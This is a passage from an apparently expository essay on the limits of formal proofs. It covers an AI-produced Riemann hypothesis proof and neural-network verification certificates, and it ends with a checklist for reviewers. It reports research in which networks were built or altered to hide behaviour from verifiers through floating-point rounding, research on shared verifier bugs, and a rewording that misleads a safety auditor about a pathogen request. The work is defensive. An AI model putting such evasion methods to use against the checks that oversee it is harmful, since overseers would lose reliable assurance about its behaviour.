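Adding a written explanation to a formal proof may not solve the problem. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who show that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof of blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but is little evidence that the explanation is right.

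The usual reply is that formalising a proof forces people to understand it better. Casselman (2008) writes in *About the Cover* that formalisation often makes even the original proof much clearer to people, and cites Gonthier's hypermaps as an example. In another case, described in a presentation by Lean (2026), Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, so Johan Commelin led a team that formalised it. The team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and Scholze described Lean as an assistant in navigating a "thick jungle".

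In both cases, though, people did the formalising and had to decide how to organise the argument. When an AI system writes the proof, nobody has to learn anything from it, so this reply is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis. The formal proof is still a reliable starting point for an explanation, because anyone who simplifies a step can run the checkers again to see whether the result still holds. Sernau's team has already removed more than 99% of the lines.

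Others have begun to work out the proof's structure. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components. It locates the main difficulty in one estimate about sums over primes, and separately verifies that this estimate implies the theorem. Rubinstein's working guide, which he wrote with the help of AI systems, was 265 pages long by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to 13 statements in the language of classical number theory, but does not yet prove any of them outright.

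How much it matters that people don't understand why a theorem is true depends on what they use it for. The 1997 proof of the ternary Goldbach theorem requires only that the generalised Riemann hypothesis be true, so it became unconditional before anyone could explain why the hypothesis holds. Someone who wants to simplify a network or predict how it will behave on new kinds of input also needs an explanation, which a checker's approval does not provide.

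## Checking a network certificate: arithmetic, verifier software and the statement proved

A reviewer of a proof about a network can use most of the checks that mathematicians applied to the Riemann hypothesis proof, such as comparing the formal statement with the intended one and running several independent checkers. The reviewer also has to check whether the proof is about the deployed network, because that network is a program running on particular hardware, not a mathematical object like the zeta function.

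### Does the proof concern the network that runs?

Most proofs treat a network's weights and outputs as real numbers and assume exact sums. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after every operation. Suppose a machine keeps four digits. Then 10,000 + 1 rounds to 10,000, so

(10,000 + 1) − 10,000 = 0, but (10,000 − 10,000) + 1 = 1.

The same thing happens in the common 32-bit format, with 16,777,216 in place of 10,000. A network adds long lists of numbers, and the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once.

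Interval arithmetic alone does not solve this. A verifier that calculates (10,000 − 10,000) + 1 gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact answer. If the deployed network adds the 1 to a large number first and rounding removes it, the network gets 0, which is outside the interval. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the real-number network, and practically sound if they hold for the deployed network. They proved that interval arithmetic and its usual refinements can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

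Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, efficiently found inputs that contradicted the results of two verifiers. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave normally under one numerical precision or order of addition and wrongly under another. One such network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. They tested ten verifier set-ups on four kinds of network, and every set-up missed the hidden behaviour in at least two kinds. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not have helped, because the verifier would still have analysed the real-number network.

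Even a formally verified program can issue a false certificate. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested such a program, which calculates with exact fractions. The program bounds how fast the predicted label's lead over the other labels can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is 2 and shrinks by at most 5 per unit of distance, the label cannot change within a distance of 0.4.

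Murray found pairs of inputs that broke these certificates in 32-bit arithmetic, but only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the usual distances, between about 0.14 and 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image. Murray then altered the weights to magnify rounding errors. An altered network for handwritten digits was still 98.33% accurate, and the program certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found a nearby image that the network labelled differently. For an altered network that classifies small colour photographs, the search refuted 370 certificates. The search can miss cases, so the true counts may be higher.

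Rounding is therefore a small risk for someone who trained the network and a larger one for someone who received it from a stranger.

Murray's remedy is to require a lead large enough to also cover the greatest effect that rounding could have anywhere in the region. This rejected all the known false certificates. The share of certified images fell only from 95.74% to 95.50% for the original digit network, but from 46.12% to 18.90% for the photograph network. Using measurements from a 64-bit run of the network raised the photograph network's share to 32.95%. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing. Rounding error is in effect another remainder that can grow from layer to layer, and the proof has to allow for the worst case.

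Compact proofs have the same gap. The program C runs in floating point and returns b, while the argument Q is about real numbers. In an appendix, Gross and colleagues explain that two more bounds would close the gap. The first, ε, bounds the rounding error in C, and the second, ε′, bounds how much the network's average score changes when it runs in floating point. The theorem would then be that the running network's accuracy is at least b − ε − ε′.

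They expect existing methods to supply both numbers but leave this to future work. The corrections are probably tiny for Max-of-K, because a single 32-bit operation normally changes a result by at most one part in about 17 million. One way to include them is to count a case as right only if the right answer leads by more than a small rounding allowance. Brute force and random testing avoid the problem if they run the deployed program on the same hardware with the same settings.

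Another approach is to analyse the network's code with general software verifiers, which take rounding into account. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, ran eight of them on 912 pieces of network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% and an incorrect one on 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. One example is the function x/(|x| + 1), which in exact arithmetic never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x.

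### Is the verifier correct?

A verifier can also be wrong about the real-number network. If one program reports a proof and another finds a counterexample, anyone can run the network on that input to see which is right. But a false proof may go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. In the 2023 verification competition, the program Marabou reported proofs for every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other entrant could refute any of them. The organisers later found that the result was unsound.

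In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a test with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to make mistakes on chosen inputs that the usual searches would miss. The resulting test had 206 false properties with hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof of one had to be an error. They found errors in the 2023 version of Marabou and in two other leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

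α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same bug. Both used a library that mishandled average pooling, a step that slides a window over an image and averages the values inside it. The library assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width. On one network that broke this assumption, both programs could report proofs of all nine false properties. Their agreement was no evidence of correctness, because they shared the faulty code. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases, and the 2025 competition, described by Kaulen and colleagues, included a version of the test.

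In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 programs had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result, NeuralSAT had 94 and the early version of Agate had 955. These figures include missing counterexamples, so they do not show how many proofs were false. A program loses 150 points for an incorrect result and earns 10 for a correct one.

Ladner and colleagues also tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that violated the stated conditions slightly, within a set tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. The new rules allow no tolerance on the input. If the network's output misses its conditions by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample earns points but does not refute another program's proof.

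Marabou can produce a certificate for each proof, using the method in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). The certificate is a tree of cases, and each final case has a list of multipliers like those in the Kepler proof. Take the earlier function f(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.5) and the claim that it never falls below −0.1. For x between 0 and 1, let b be the output of the second unit. A counterexample would have to satisfy these conditions:

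- x − b ≤ −0.1
- b − x/2 ≤ 0
- −x ≤ 0

Multiplying the last condition by 1/2 and adding all three gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible. The checker has to do this arithmetic and confirm that the straight-line bound on b is valid and that the cases cover every x. If a rounding error has led the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), certificates use a lot of memory, and the verifier has to switch off some of its optimisations to produce them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method that shrinks certificates by 37% to 82% on average and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%. The 2026 competition still did not require certificates for proofs, although its organisers call this a long-term goal.

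Marabou's original proof checker was an ordinary C++ program that could make rounding errors, so it needed checking too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) replaces it with a version written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and formally proves the mathematics behind the multipliers. An earlier paper on the project, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), describes faster modes that use unverified data structures or accept parts of a proof without checking them. A reviewer should therefore ask which mode produced the result.

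*TorchLean* (2026) divides the work in a similar way, using Lean. An outside program searches for bounds on every step of a network's calculation and saves them in a file. Lean then recalculates each bound from the ones before it and compares the results. Users have to trust Lean's definition of the network and a small checker, but not the search program.

Compact proofs rely more on human readers. For Max-of-K, the parts have these forms:

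| Part | Published form | What a reviewer has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Q, the general argument | Written theorems and proofs | The reasoning |
| C, the computation | Written algorithms and public code | That the code matches the algorithms |
| Record of running C | Not in the paper | The output, by running the code again |
| Effect of rounding | Left to future work | Whether the bound has room for it |

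Gross and colleagues note that a conventional logical system, such as Isabelle's, could express the whole proof. A formal proof of Q would verify the reasoning but would not by itself show that the code computes C.

Murray's work on rounding is partly formal. The theory has a formal proof in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, which assumes a few standard facts about matrices as axioms. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. On three networks, its real-number part gave exactly the same results as the formally verified program.

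Murray gave up some formal assurance for speed. For the photograph network, the verified program took tens of hours to bound the singular values using exact fractions, while the new method took 19.5 seconds.

### Is the statement the one that matters?

Mathematicians usually agree on a theorem's statement before anyone proves it, as they have with the Riemann hypothesis. For a network, the people who write the proof often write the statement too, and may have to choose one they can prove.

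The cubic proof for Max-of-K certifies an accuracy of 95.31% when every sequence is equally likely, so it allows an error rate of up to 4.69%. If no sequence in real use is more than ten times as likely as under that assumption, the error rate could be up to 46.9%. If some sequences are more than about 21 times as likely, the average alone may guarantee nothing. For example, only 2,401 sequences consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6, the range where the copying table tends to fail. A user who enters only these sequences could get a wrong answer every time without contradicting the theorem.

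Gross and colleagues can reweight the groups of inputs in their proof to match real use. They warn that the bound may be poor if the new distribution is very different, because the proof may have used too little computation on the inputs that now carry the most weight.

Averages also work poorly for rare, severe failures. Suppose we count each of a medical assistant's ordinary mistakes as 1 unit of harm and each dangerous one as a million. If a proof leaves 4.69% of inputs unsettled and any of them might be dangerous, the lowest upper bound it can give on average harm is about 46,900 units, even if the assistant never gives a dangerous answer.

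A separate theorem about dangerous answers would be clearer, but it cannot leave many cases unsettled, because even a few unsettled cases could contain every dangerous answer.

A claim about every input in a region can also fail to cover what matters in practice, because the region may be too small. One competition benchmark tests vision networks for indoor robots. The verifier must determine whether the label stays the same when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Such proofs are useful for comparing verifiers, but they cover much smaller movements than a working robot's camera makes.

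Some behaviour has no formal definition. Gross and colleagues can use any measure of performance "for which we have a formal specification", but nobody has one for "gives no dangerous advice", so researchers have to prove a different property that they hope is close enough.

The competition's sentence filters show how large the difference can be. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. The benchmark's designers generated variants of such a question with typing errors, changed words and rephrasings, and converted each variant into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contains all these lists. The verifier has to prove that the filter gives the right label everywhere in the box.

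The box may contain points that no sentence produces, and a rephrasing that nobody generated may lie outside it. The proof also does not cover the separate network that converts sentences into numbers. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, but this does not show that the filters recognise every way of asking the question.

Ladner and Althoff give an example of how rephrasing a request can matter. A safety auditor reads the features that a readable imitation of a language model displays for a request about growing a pathogen. After a small change of wording, the main features describe workplace culture instead, and the auditor would let the request through. Their certificate limits the numerical difference between the imitation and the model, but it doesn't establish whether the request is dangerous, which is what the auditor needs to know.

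People can also make mistakes when writing a property for a verifier. The competition's original format had no precise syntax, so each program interpreted it slightly differently. A new version with a formal grammar came into use in 2026, but a grammar cannot detect every mistake. A specification in this format describes a counterexample. If it accidentally requires an input to be both above 1 and below 0, no counterexample can exist, so the verifier will correctly report that the property is proved, but the proof will be useless.

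### A checklist for reviewers

- **Is the proof about the program that runs?** It should either fix the precision and the order of operations or include an allowance for rounding. The networks that Szász and colleagues built changed their behaviour with these settings.
- **Where did the weights come from?** In Murray's tests, false certificates for test images at normal distances appeared only after someone had altered the weights.
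- **Has the verifier passed tests with hidden counterexamples?** The tests should include the kinds of layer that the network uses, because the shared bug affected only average pooling.
- **Do the programs that agree share any code?** α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because they used the same library.
- **Who or what checked the certificate?** The checker may have skipped parts of it, as Marabou's Imandra checker can. For a compact proof, ask whether anyone has compared the code with the written algorithms.
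- **Do the inputs in the theorem resemble those in real use?** The 95.31% bound for Max-of-K may say nothing about users who enter only small numbers, and the robot benchmark covers only tiny camera movements.
- **What does the formal property leave out?** For the sentence filters, it leaves out any rephrasing outside the box.
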